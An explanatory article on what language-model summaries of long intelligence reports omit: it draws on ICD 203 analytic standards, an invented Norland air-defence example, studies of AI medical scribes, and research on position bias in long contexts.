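# What language-model summaries of long intelligence reports leave out

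## Intelligence reports and the models that summarise them

In a finished intelligence report, analysts set out what they think is happening, how likely they think it is and how good their evidence is. The report goes to someone who has to make a decision, such as a military commander or a minister. Reports can run to dozens of pages, and busy readers want a summary. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now write one in seconds.

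A summary of an intelligence report can be accurate in every detail and still mislead. The model may have left out the analysts' doubts, a disagreement between agencies, or evidence on page 31 against the main conclusion. A summary omission is information the reader needs that is in the source but not in the summary. Someone who has read only the summary can't easily spot an omission, so it helps to begin with what analysts put into a report.

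### What a finished report contains

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203, sets the rules in the United States. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence University (2024) traces the rules to a 2004 law. After the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress wanted someone to check whether reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties". The first version of the directive followed in 2007, and the current text dates from January 2015, with small amendments since. Agencies still apply it. In February 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 of the agency's products retracted or substantively revised because, according to the CIA (2026), they fell short of the tradecraft standards and of political independence.

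Under ICD 203, the main message comes first. In a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of US intelligence report, it appears in a section of key judgments at the front. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, drew on 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994 and describe the key judgments as a kind of executive summary. They found that these sections often single out some possibilities for readers' special attention, while other explanations tend to get limited discussion in a separate section. A model that relies on the front pages will therefore repeat the report writers' choice of which possibilities to emphasise.

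After the key judgments, a report gives the support for them. Analysts should describe their sources, including how much access a source had to the facts, what motives or biases might affect the account, how old the information is and whether an adversary might be deceiving them. Access matters a great deal because someone who stood next to a missile launcher and someone who heard about it secondhand can supply the same sentence. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses the overall strengths and weaknesses of the evidence and explains which sources matter most to the main judgments. Analysts should distinguish information from assumptions and name indicators, which are future events that would change their minds.

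Intelligence reports should also assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have large effects. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain why this is hard. Suppose an analyst in 2012 thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Syria's president will survive the year in power and a 40 percent chance that he will fall. If she must name one outcome and scores a point for being right, she names survival and expects 0.6 points. If she reports both probabilities and her score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, she expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points, which is 0.08 lower. Grading analysts on their "batting average" therefore rewards them for naming a single outcome and leaving out the less likely one, however much it would matter. Grading a summary only on whether it states the main point encourages the same omission.

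The report should also include contrary evidence and dissents. When two agencies differ significantly, the directive requires analysts to point out the difference to the reader. These requirements serve an aim stated in ODNI's standard on accuracy, that the message a reader receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send". A machine-made summary adds another step between the analyst and the reader.

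### Likelihood and confidence

Everyday words for probability are slippery, so ICD 203 ties them to numbers. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
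| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst who writes that an attack is "likely" or will "probably" happen is giving it a chance of between 55 and 80 percent. ODNI discourages mixing the two sets of terms in one report, and analysts who do so must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale excludes 0 and 100 percent, so removing "probably" from a judgment expresses a certainty that no term on the scale covers.

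Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how solid the basis of a judgment is, including how much evidence there is, how good the sources are, and how well the analysts understand the subject. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of heads for a coin that somebody has already tossed ten thousand times, and a 50 percent chance of a win for one side in a match between two football teams the forecaster has never seen play. The likelihood is the same, but confidence is high for the coin and low for the match, where news of one injured striker could change the forecast a lot. A decision-maker needs to know both likelihood and confidence, because a low-confidence judgment is often a reason to wait or to look again.

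Analysts usually give confidence as low, moderate or high, and ICD 203 forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, this rule arose after senior readers complained that they could not tell what the confidence statements meant, particularly when the same sentence also gave a likelihood. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the staff who prepared the most senior products, including material for the President's Daily Brief, to use separate statements. The rule became part of ICD 203 in 2015.

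Confusion persisted because ICD 203 has never defined the three confidence levels, and agencies that agreed on the labels disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first, while some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The university's researchers suspect that most reports default to "moderate". They also doubt that probability and confidence can be fully independent, since the same factors affect both. In their example, an analyst can say with moderate confidence that the imaginary country of Sylvania "probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow". It makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, because an analyst with poor evidence should not be 95 percent sure.

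Because the event and the evidence are described in separate sentences, whoever summarises the page can keep the sentence about the event and cut the one about the evidence. The summary will look complete even though the reader needs both.

### How a model shortens a report

Software first splits the report into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 500 words a page, a 60-page report has about 30,000 words, or roughly 40,000 tokens. The report and the user's instructions must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. The windows of current leading models hold several times that many tokens. The model then writes the summary one token at a time, choosing each based on the report, the instructions and the words already written. If the instructions set a limit of 60 words, the model has one word for every 500 in the report. Unless someone asks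 for a check or builds one in, the process may not include any check that the summary keeps each important caveat.

For large archives, developers often add a search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation. A search program picks out passages that seem relevant to the user's question, and the model works from those alone. If the search misses a caveat, even a perfect summariser would leave it out.

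### What agencies do with models now

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that the agency intends to build into its analysts' software. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said the tools would "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would leave the thinking to the analysts. However, drafting key judgments involves some of that thinking, because it means deciding which of many findings go on the first page and which are omitted.

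Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says AI wrote the report with no human involvement, but the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Neither account explains who checked the text or what they checked it against. Ellis expects AI co-workers on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, as Semafor reported, and officers managing teams of AI agents within a decade.

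The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, plans to use AI at an earlier stage, to sift raw data. At a conference in September 2026, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, David Imbordino, spoke of using AI to "triage so much more" of what the agency collects and to get "to the nuggets" faster, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. CIO Dive quotes him on a future in which AI examines "disparate pieces of information" to find things that people can act on. These plans are not evidence that the agency lets models summarise finished reports.

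Whether a model's summary can satisfy ICD 203 is an open question. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, a reconnaissance unit, asks how anyone could verify that a model meets the directive's standards and whether "LLM-generated intelligence summaries" can be trustworthy. The staff call models with retrieval "exceptionally good" at overviews of long documents, and the ability to summarise everything the agencies know on a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore". They worry that models invent facts and sources, give different answers to identical inputs and are hard to explain. They do not mention omissions, though a summary with no invented facts could still breach the directive by leaving material out.

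An earlier attempt to grade AI tools by the same rules has a similar gap. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, turned the directive's nine tradecraft standards into a checklist, with each standard scored from 0 to 3. One of their imagined tools sorts an analyst's incoming material into topics and summarises each topic. It earns a "good" for separating information from judgment if it states how many reports the summary is based on and links to them. It scores poorly on alternatives if it doesn't offer other possible topics, titles or summaries when the data warrant them. These tests are sensible, and links to the source help, but a tool could score well on alternatives by offering three different summaries even if all three left out the analysts' own alternative explanation.

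*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review from July, finds that studies regularly fail to distinguish between drafting a document that looks like an intelligence report and producing verified intelligence. Models can do the drafting, and one system in the review reached 96 percent accuracy in its citations. But in another study, which followed analysts' work on cyber threats from first sorting to final report, no model wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions, such as who was behind an attack. The reviewed studies predate the models released in autumn 2026, so that failure may already be out of date. The citation score has a more lasting limit, because it covers only the claims in a report and does not measure whether important ones are missing.

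The working environment can also discourage caution. In the essay *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and easy reading can gradually make it harder to sustain restraint in judgment, and that the pressure rarely shows up as an immediate error. The essay includes no measurements. Still, caveats slow readers down, so people who value a tool for its speed have a reason to prefer summaries without them.

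### The launcher report

Most finished intelligence is secret, and no public study appears to have counted what models leave out of it. This section therefore uses an invented example, a 60-page report about a country called Norland. The report's reader commands an air transport unit that flies into Tarn, an airfield near Norland's border.

On page 1 the analysts write that Norland has probably moved twelve air-defence launchers to the port of Vell since early March. In the next sentence they say they have low confidence in this judgment. "Probably" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent, and low confidence means that figure could change quickly.

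The reasons appear much later in the document. Page 31 describes infrared images from three nights on which the launchers stayed as cold as the ground around them. Real launchers with crews would have had warm engines and generators, so the analysts treat the images as evidence that these are decoys. According to page 44, the main source never saw the launchers and was repeating what a dock worker had told him. On page 52, one agency dissents because it believes the real launchers never left their home base.

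Now suppose that the commander's staff ask a model for a summary of 60 words and receive this:

> Analysts judge that Norland has moved twelve air-defence launchers to the port of Vell since early March. These launchers can reach targets about 90 kilometres away, which would put flights into Tarn airfield within range. Vell has a rail link, fuel stores and hardened shelters. Three indicators, including radar deliveries, would point to a further deployment there.

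The numbers, places, range, shelters and indicators in the summary all come from the report. A strict checker might object to the missing "probably", but would find no false detail. Of the points on pages 1, 31, 44 and 52, the summary keeps only the move itself. It omits the likelihood term, the confidence level, the evidence of decoys, the weakness of the source and the dissent. The analysts had included all five in the report, as they are supposed to under ICD 203.

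A commander who reads only the summary has good reason to reroute flights that afternoon and no reason to open page 31. After reading all 60 pages, the same commander would probably ask for another satellite pass before changing anything.

The word limit did not force this result. Forty words are enough for everything that went missing:

> Norland has probably moved twelve air-defence launchers to Vell. Confidence is low because the main source had no direct access. Infrared images suggest that the launchers are decoys. One agency dissents and judges that the real launchers never left their bases.

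## What counts as an omission and how often summaries contain one

The 60-word summary of the launcher report leaves out 99.8 percent of the words in its source, and most of them are no loss. If page 20 gives the year Norland dredged the port, the commander doesn't need it. An absent fact counts as an omission when it would have changed what this particular reader believes or does, as the infrared evidence of decoys on page 31 clearly would have.

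Medical researchers have done most of the counting of omissions so far, using similar tests. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, asked doctors to compare consultations with model-written notes. The doctors marked a sentence from the consultation as omitted if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. They called the omission "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, separate whether a clinician would put the information in a summary, which depends on the reader, from whether the summary covers it, which depends mostly on the text.

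It can still be hard to decide whether a summary covers a fact, because documents repeat themselves. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to delete single facts from medical notes. Of the 1,791 facts they mapped, 32 percent appeared in more than one place. In 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, the edited note failed their check, mostly because some trace of the fact survived or the text no longer read naturally. A summary of the launcher report that used the phrase "suspected launchers" would likewise keep a trace of the decoy evidence, but leaving out the images would still be an omission, because the commander wouldn't know they exist.

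### Faithfulness and coverage

Faithfulness is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. A checker measures it by looking up each claim in the source. Coverage, which some researchers call recall or completeness, is the share of the source's important facts that the summary contains. A checker measures it by looking for each of those facts in the summary.

The 60-word launcher summary makes about seven claims: the launchers moved to Vell, their range is about 90 kilometres, Tarn lies within it, the port has a rail link, it has fuel stores, it has hardened shelters, and certain indicators would point to a further deployment. The report supports all seven, so faithfulness is 100 percent. Counting the missing "probably" as an error would lower it to six out of seven, or 86 percent, which is still high. Yet the summary omits all five things the analysts wrote to limit their main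 judgment.

Faithfulness and coverage can move in opposite directions. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a Qwen model with a version of it trained to reason at length before answering. On questions about whole novels, the reasoning version's faithfulness was about 13 percentage points higher, but its coverage was 7 points lower, meaning it left out more.

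### How to measure coverage

The first step is to split the source into single facts, each small enough that a checker can say whether a summary contains it. Next, each fact gets a weight for how much it matters to the reader. The checker then goes down the list and marks each fact as present or absent. The score is

weighted coverage = (sum of the weights of the facts present) ÷ (sum of the weights of all facts on the list)

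The table applies this to ten facts from the launcher report. One set of weights is for the commander, with 3 for any fact that could change the decision about flights into Tarn and 1 for the rest. The other is for an analyst who studies Norland's ports and railways. The 40-word summary is the short version that kept the analysts' doubts.

| Fact in the report | Weight for the commander | Weight for the port analyst | In the 60-word summary | In the 40-word summary |
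|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers moved to Vell | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| The move is only probable | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| Confidence is low | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| Infrared images suggest decoys | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| Main source had no direct access | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| One agency dissents | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| Tarn is within the launchers' range | 3 | 1 | yes | no |
| Vell has a rail link | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
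| Vell has fuel stores and shelters | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
| Indicators of a further deployment | 1 | 3 | yes | no |

If every fact counts equally, the 60-word summary scores 5 out of 10 and the 40-word summary scores 6 out of 10. With the commander's weights, the 60-word summary scores 9 out of 24 (37.5 percent) and the 40-word summary scores 18 out of 24 (75 percent). With the port analyst's weights, the 60-word summary scores 13 out of 18 (72 percent) and the 40-word summary scores 8 out of 18 (44 percent). Because the same summary can score so differently for different readers, a coverage score means little without a description of the reader.

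The score also depends on how the list divides the facts. If fuel stores and shelters count as two facts, the summaries tie at 6 out of 11 under equal weights. An average can hide a serious gap. A summary with everything except the infrared images would score 87.5 percent on the commander's weights, and the commander might still reroute the flights. Reporting the most heavily weighted missing facts alongside the score is safer. The weights are also open to dispute, and those from two leading models barely agreed until Fox and colleagues supplied a written rubric.

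Experts can write the list by hand, or a model can do it at scale, as when Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o extract more than 22,000 facts from 16 novels. A summary written by a human expert is an unreliable substitute for the list, because it can leave out facts too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes that other researchers use as answer keys against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and in the first collection more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts. Grading a summary against an intelligence report's own key judgments would have a similar problem, because a summary that repeated page 1 of the launcher report and left out page 31 would get full marks.

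### Audits of AI clinical notes

The largest body of evidence concerns AI scribes, which listen to doctor-patient conversations and draft the medical notes. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two commercial scribes using scripts made from 11 real consultations. Researchers and junior doctors read the scripts aloud to the scribes, and the junior doctors then found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's.

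In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) used checklists of the facts that a good note should contain, which clinical experts wrote for each of 14 simulated visits. ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes per visit from a one-line instruction, and omissions made up 86.3 percent of the errors. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of simulated visits to five digital scribes, again with a checklist for each case. Omissions made up 76.3 percent of the scribes' errors.

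These percentages are easy to misread. They are shares of all errors, so they don't show how many facts went missing. If a scribe stopped inventing things altogether, its omission share would rise to 100 percent without a single extra omission. Omissions per note are easier to compare, and they follow from the counts that each team published:

| Study | Omissions as a share of errors | Omissions per note | How checkers found them |
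|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 54% and 83% | 2.0 | Junior doctors read the notes for errors |
| Asgari and colleagues | 90% | 3.8 | Two doctors went through each transcript sentence by sentence |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76% | about 12.5 | Expert checklist for each visit |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86% | about 20 | Expert checklist for each visit |

The shares are fairly similar, but the number of omissions per note varies tenfold. Different scribes and instructions explain some of that variation, but the checklists probably explain more. A doctor who reads a note without a checklist has to remember what the note should include.

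The checklist studies also come closest to measuring coverage. In Anderson and colleagues' tests, the four commercial scribes omitted between 13 and 19 percent of the key facts on average, and a free one omitted 34 percent. Nine of the thirteen errors that could have caused severe harm or death involved omissions. Two scribes, for example, left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The gaps were also hard to predict, so a user can't simply learn what a tool tends to drop and look for that. All five scribes got the same fact right only 36 percent of the time, and all five failed on just 4 percent of the facts. When Kernberg and colleagues ran the same transcript three times, nearly 30 percent of the facts were right in only one or two of the three notes.

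The study by Asgari and colleagues is the most detailed. Fifty doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 had written under 18 different set-ups. They marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 percent) as omitted, and 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47 percent) as hallucinations, meaning that the transcript did not support them. The raw counts are a better comparison than the two rates, which have different denominators. The omission rate makes omissions look rarer than they were because its denominator includes every greeting and aside in the conversation. The researchers stress that hallucinations were more often major, at 44 percent against 16.7 percent, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84 because there were so many more omissions overall.

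In the same study, adding a style guide and other rules to the prompt reduced major omissions from 61 to zero in one series of trials with 25 notes each. The overall rate of 3.45 percent is therefore an average over good and bad prompts. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which clinicians' own notes had about four omissions each, close to GPT-4's average of 3.8, although different reviewers counted the omissions in the two studies.

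Hospital records provide similar evidence. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations in 147 summaries that they used in their work, according to Lin and colleagues. The gap was much smaller in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, where 47 percent of GPT-4's summaries contained an omission and 42 percent a hallucination. The average error in that study had a low potential for harm. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and showed two clinicians possible omissions from each summary. On average, each summary had 5.6 omissions that at least one clinician confirmed. The true number could be higher, because the clinicians judged only the top ten candidates from each detection method.

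### Why the rates disagree

In *One note in three*, an audit from August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues tested directly how much the method of counting affects the count. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. A language model proposed thousands of possible errors and discarded those it considered unimportant. The remaining 5,898 went to two LLM judges, language models prompted to check another model's output against its source. The researchers told the judges to reject every candidate they defensibly could, and a third model broke ties. This left 618 findings, which appeared in 31.3 percent of the notes.

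Omissions made up 23.1 percent of those findings, far below the 54 to 86.3 percent in the earlier audits. To test how much their standard mattered, the researchers changed only the judges' instruction for 1,295 of the candidates. The judges accepted 9.3 percent under the strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one. The choice of judge also mattered, as one model flagged 27.8 percent of the sampled notes under the strict instruction and the other flagged 54.8 percent.

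A strict standard gives fewer false alarms, but it also rejects real errors. Two clinicians reviewed 13 candidates that the judges had rejected despite rating them important, and considered all 13 genuine. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in those sittings, including the ones the judges had upheld, so they may have been inclined to agree with any flag.

Some of the disagreement between reported omission rates disappears when researchers count the same thing. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4 percent of notes. In an earlier study that also counted by note, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported omissions in 18 percent. Before comparing two omission rates, a reader should check what each is a percentage of and how strict the checkers were, because a vendor can lower the reported rate by changing either.

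### Longer documents

The text from a doctor's visit is a few pages long at most, but novels are closer in length to a big intelligence report. Deng and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on books that averaged 101,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the launcher report. Each model received a whole book and wrote a summary in reply to a question about one part of it. The researchers had sorted the relevant facts into main themes, supporting points and details.

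Overall, the summaries contained between 33 and 40 percent of the facts. The models kept 76 to 95 percent of the main themes, 43 to 64 percent of the supporting points and 11 to 38 percent of the details. Longer summaries did not contain noticeably more of the facts. Coverage also depended on where in the book a fact appeared.

The overall score of 33 percent gave every fact the same weight, and many details in a novel are dispensable, so the score doesn't mean that two-thirds of what readers needed was missing. The drop from themes to details is more worrying for intelligence than the overall score. The dock worker on page 44 of the launcher report would count as a detail in a novel, but he gives the report's readers a reason to doubt its main conclusion.

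The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a test of a model that summarised transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Technical specialists checked every summary before use and withdrew 9 percent because they were inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation doesn't report the two faults separately, so the omission rate by the specialists' standard could be anywhere from near zero to 9 percent.

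Officials with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent. Of the 26 who answered a survey, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent felt it gave them the right amount of information, and 23 percent were not fully confident in it. The summaries had no references to the transcript, so officials had to search it to check a point. A sample of decisions showed no change in quality, but the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, and officials still had to follow the usual decision process. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if unchecked summaries replaced the transcripts. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament in March 2026, still described the tool as one that officials had piloted.

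### Threat-intelligence reports

One of the closest public tests to intelligence work comes from Microsoft, whose security analysts turn public articles about cyberattacks into reports for customers. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is based on that workflow and tests GPT-4o, o3-mini and two OpenAI models with extra training on security data. In one task, the models described who was behind the attack in each of 412 articles and what had caused it. An LLM judge scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 on several qualities. After two rounds of adjustment, its verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 95 percent of the time.

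o3-mini's answers about who was responsible scored 4.75 for clarity but only 3.17 for comprehensiveness, while GPT-4o's scored 2.02 and 1.15. Explanations of the cause were better, with o3-mini scoring 4.58 for comprehensiveness. Expert reviewers often complained that the drafts were incomplete. One called a text "generally accurate but sparse" and asked for more context. The gap between clarity and comprehensiveness is a concern because a clear, well-written paragraph gives readers little reason to suspect that something is missing.

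In another task, the models had to identify the attackers' techniques and match them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. Experts had labelled 1,565 techniques in the articles. The models found between 14 and 23 percent of them, and most of the techniques they named were wrong.

Neither result measures omissions alone. The experts wanted background on the attackers that wasn't in the original article, such as their past campaigns and usual victims, so its absence from a summary isn't an omission. A model may also have noticed a technique in an article but matched it to the wrong catalogue entry. The test does show that a draft on this kind of material can read well and still lack the detail its readers need.

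### From medicine to intelligence

The transcripts in Asgari and colleagues' study had about 110 sentences each, and a note could skip most of them without harm because conversations contain a lot of padding. Analysts and editors have already cut what they thought the reader didn't need from a finished intelligence report, so a larger share of what remains is likely to matter. An omission rate like 3.45 percent of sentences is therefore no guide to what a model would leave out of such a report.

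Summaries of intelligence reports may also have to be much shorter relative to their source. The visits in Anderson and colleagues' study lasted 13 minutes on average, or roughly 2,000 words of speech, and the notes averaged 444 words, more than one for every five spoken. The launcher summary could use only one word for every 500 in its source. At that length a model must drop nearly everything, so the result depends on how well it selects what the reader needs.

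Summarising intelligence reports is easier in some ways than writing medical notes from speech. Scribes can mishear, and in the same study about a fifth of the errors in their transcripts carried over into the notes. A model that reads a written report avoids that problem. US reports also follow ICD 203, so a checker knows in advance what to look for. Medical notes have a similar advantage in their standard headings, where a blank next to "allergies" is easy to see. But a summary of an intelligence report is usually a paragraph or two of prose, where an omission leaves no visible gap.

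The biggest difference may be who reads the summary. Biro and colleagues point out that omissions are hard for doctors to catch, because they have to recall the conversation to notice that something is missing. The commander has never seen the infrared images and has nothing to recall, so he or she would probably miss an omission that a doctor might correct before signing.

The age of the evidence adds to the uncertainty, because no study here covers this autumn's leading models, which may well leave out less. GPT-4 wrote the notes in two of the clinical studies, and the models that read the novels date from 2024. The scribes that Fox and colleagues audited are more recent, from June and August 2026, and they still omitted important facts.

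Some of this pattern should still hold for intelligence reports. Omissions outnumbered inventions in most of the audits, and the results on novels suggest that models keep the main theme of a long text far more reliably than its details. The omission rate for intelligence reports is unknown, and researchers have not built the tools to measure it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* reviewed 74 studies and found plenty of work on collecting and analysing information, little on verification or reporting, and no shared test. An agency could run its own test on old reports by asking the people who had to act on them which facts would have changed their decisions, then checking whether a model's summary keeps those facts.

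## Evidence in the middle of a long document

The 60-word launcher summary kept the claim on page 1 but left out the evidence on pages 31, 44 and 52. This may be partly because language models often use the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle, which researchers call a position effect.

### The discovery

The best-known demonstration is *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (2023), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer. They moved that document to different places in the stack. The models answered best when it came first or last, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5's score fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

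Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, looked for the same pattern in summaries. They tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on six collections of news stories, research papers and other texts, most with five documents or sections per example. A checking program compared each summary sentence with each document and matched it to the one that supported it best. In four of the collections, summaries were generally less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last.

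To test position more directly, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the same documents in different orders, and the results were mixed. On one collection of short scientific texts, faithfulness was 62.1 percent with the most important document in the middle, 67.6 percent with it first and 68.2 percent with it last. But on two collections of research papers, faithfulness was slightly higher with that document in the middle than at either end. On a collection with 100 documents per example, averaging 88,000 words, faithfulness was 21.9 points higher with it last than with it first. The researchers suspect that models focus more on the end of a text once it passes a certain length.

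A dip in faithfulness is also different from an omission, because a summary that ignored the middle documents completely could still score 100 percent.

### Why models favour the ends

A language model stores each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into the list. In most chatbots, a rule called causal masking lets a token take information only from itself and the tokens before it. Far more tokens can therefore draw on the first token than on one from the last page. Each layer also has a residual connection, which carries a token's existing numbers forward and adds the new information to them. The model uses the final token's list to choose its next word, so a passage can affect the summary only if information from it reaches that list.

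Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that causal masking and residual connections create the U shape before a model has learned anything. A text of four tokens and a model with two layers are enough to see why. Without training, each token spreads its attention roughly evenly over the tokens it can see. In the first layer, token 2 takes half its content from token 1 and half from itself, token 3 takes a third from each of the first three, and token 4 takes a quarter from each of the four. In the second layer token 4 again takes a quarter from each, but by now all of them contain some of token 1. The share of token 1 in the result is

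¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 52 percent

while token 4's own share is only ¼ × ¼, or 6 percent. Now suppose that residual connections preserve half of each token's old content in each layer. Token 4 keeps much more of itself, and the lowest share is no longer at the end:

| Share of the final token's content | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
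| Attention and residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Extra layers strengthen the pull of the opening. In a long text, let x be a passage's position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With H layers and no residual connections, the passage's influence on the final token is

influence = (ln 1/x)^(H − 1) ÷ (H − 1)!

where 1 would be an even share. With two layers, a passage 1 percent of the way in has an influence of 4.6 and a passage at the halfway point has 0.69. With six layers, the figure for the halfway point drops to about 0.001. Residual connections raise the middle somewhat, because information can skip some layers and pass through others, but they help the final token far more.

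Chowdhury checked the theory on an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers, measuring how much a small change to each of 2,048 tokens would alter the final token's numbers. The ranking of positions by influence matched the theory almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. Removing rotary position encoding from the untrained model made almost no difference, although engineers often blame the weak middle on this method of marking word order, which favours nearby words. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training, and training raised this to about 1,000 times.

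Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, put more weight on what training rewards. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models trained to repeat the whole list in any order learned to do so almost perfectly, usually starting with the first item. Those trained to repeat only the last one to seven items did better on items nearer the end. When GPT-2 models had to learn both tasks together, their recall of the full list took on the U shape. A larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything, though it tended to start from one end or the other.

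According to this account, models learn to favour the start and end of a text because finishing a sentence in their training text mostly requires the last few words, but sometimes requires a name from many pages earlier. The design of the model still matters. A recurrent network, an older type of model that also works from left to right, favoured the start of the list too, but T5, which can read its input in both directions, didn't.

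The researchers also tested the role of attention sinks, which are opening tokens that attract a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the advantage of the first items and reduced recall across the whole list. The disruption had no significant effect on the task of repeating the last few items, so models seem to rely on separate mechanisms to recall the start and end of a list.

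In both accounts, left-to-right processing favours the beginning. Chowdhury attributes the end's advantage to residual connections, while Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards recent information. Chowdhury measured influence, and cautions that it doesn't directly show whether a model can retrieve a fact. Salvatore and colleagues measured recall, and some of their models recalled a full list almost perfectly despite causal masking and residual connections. A built-in bias therefore doesn't make the middle unusable, at least for short lists.

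The training account is also incomplete, because a list of nouns is very different from the text that commercial models learn from, and the study didn't measure how often each demand occurs in that text. Both accounts may be partly right, and training may strengthen or weaken a bias in the design. Researchers could test this by training models on material that rewards use of the middle, as Chowdhury proposes, and checking whether the weak spot disappears.

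### How large the effect is now

For questions with a single answer, the effect has become small in the best models. Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with newer models. They put the document that held the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last among 20, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions:

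| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2, size not public | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English is about ten questions out of 500. Some gap would probably appear by chance even in a model with no position effect, because the measure subtracts the lowest of five scores from the highest. Most models still did somewhat better at the ends than in the middle. Some big models had larger gaps in Arabic, so results in English may not carry over for agencies that work with foreign-language material.

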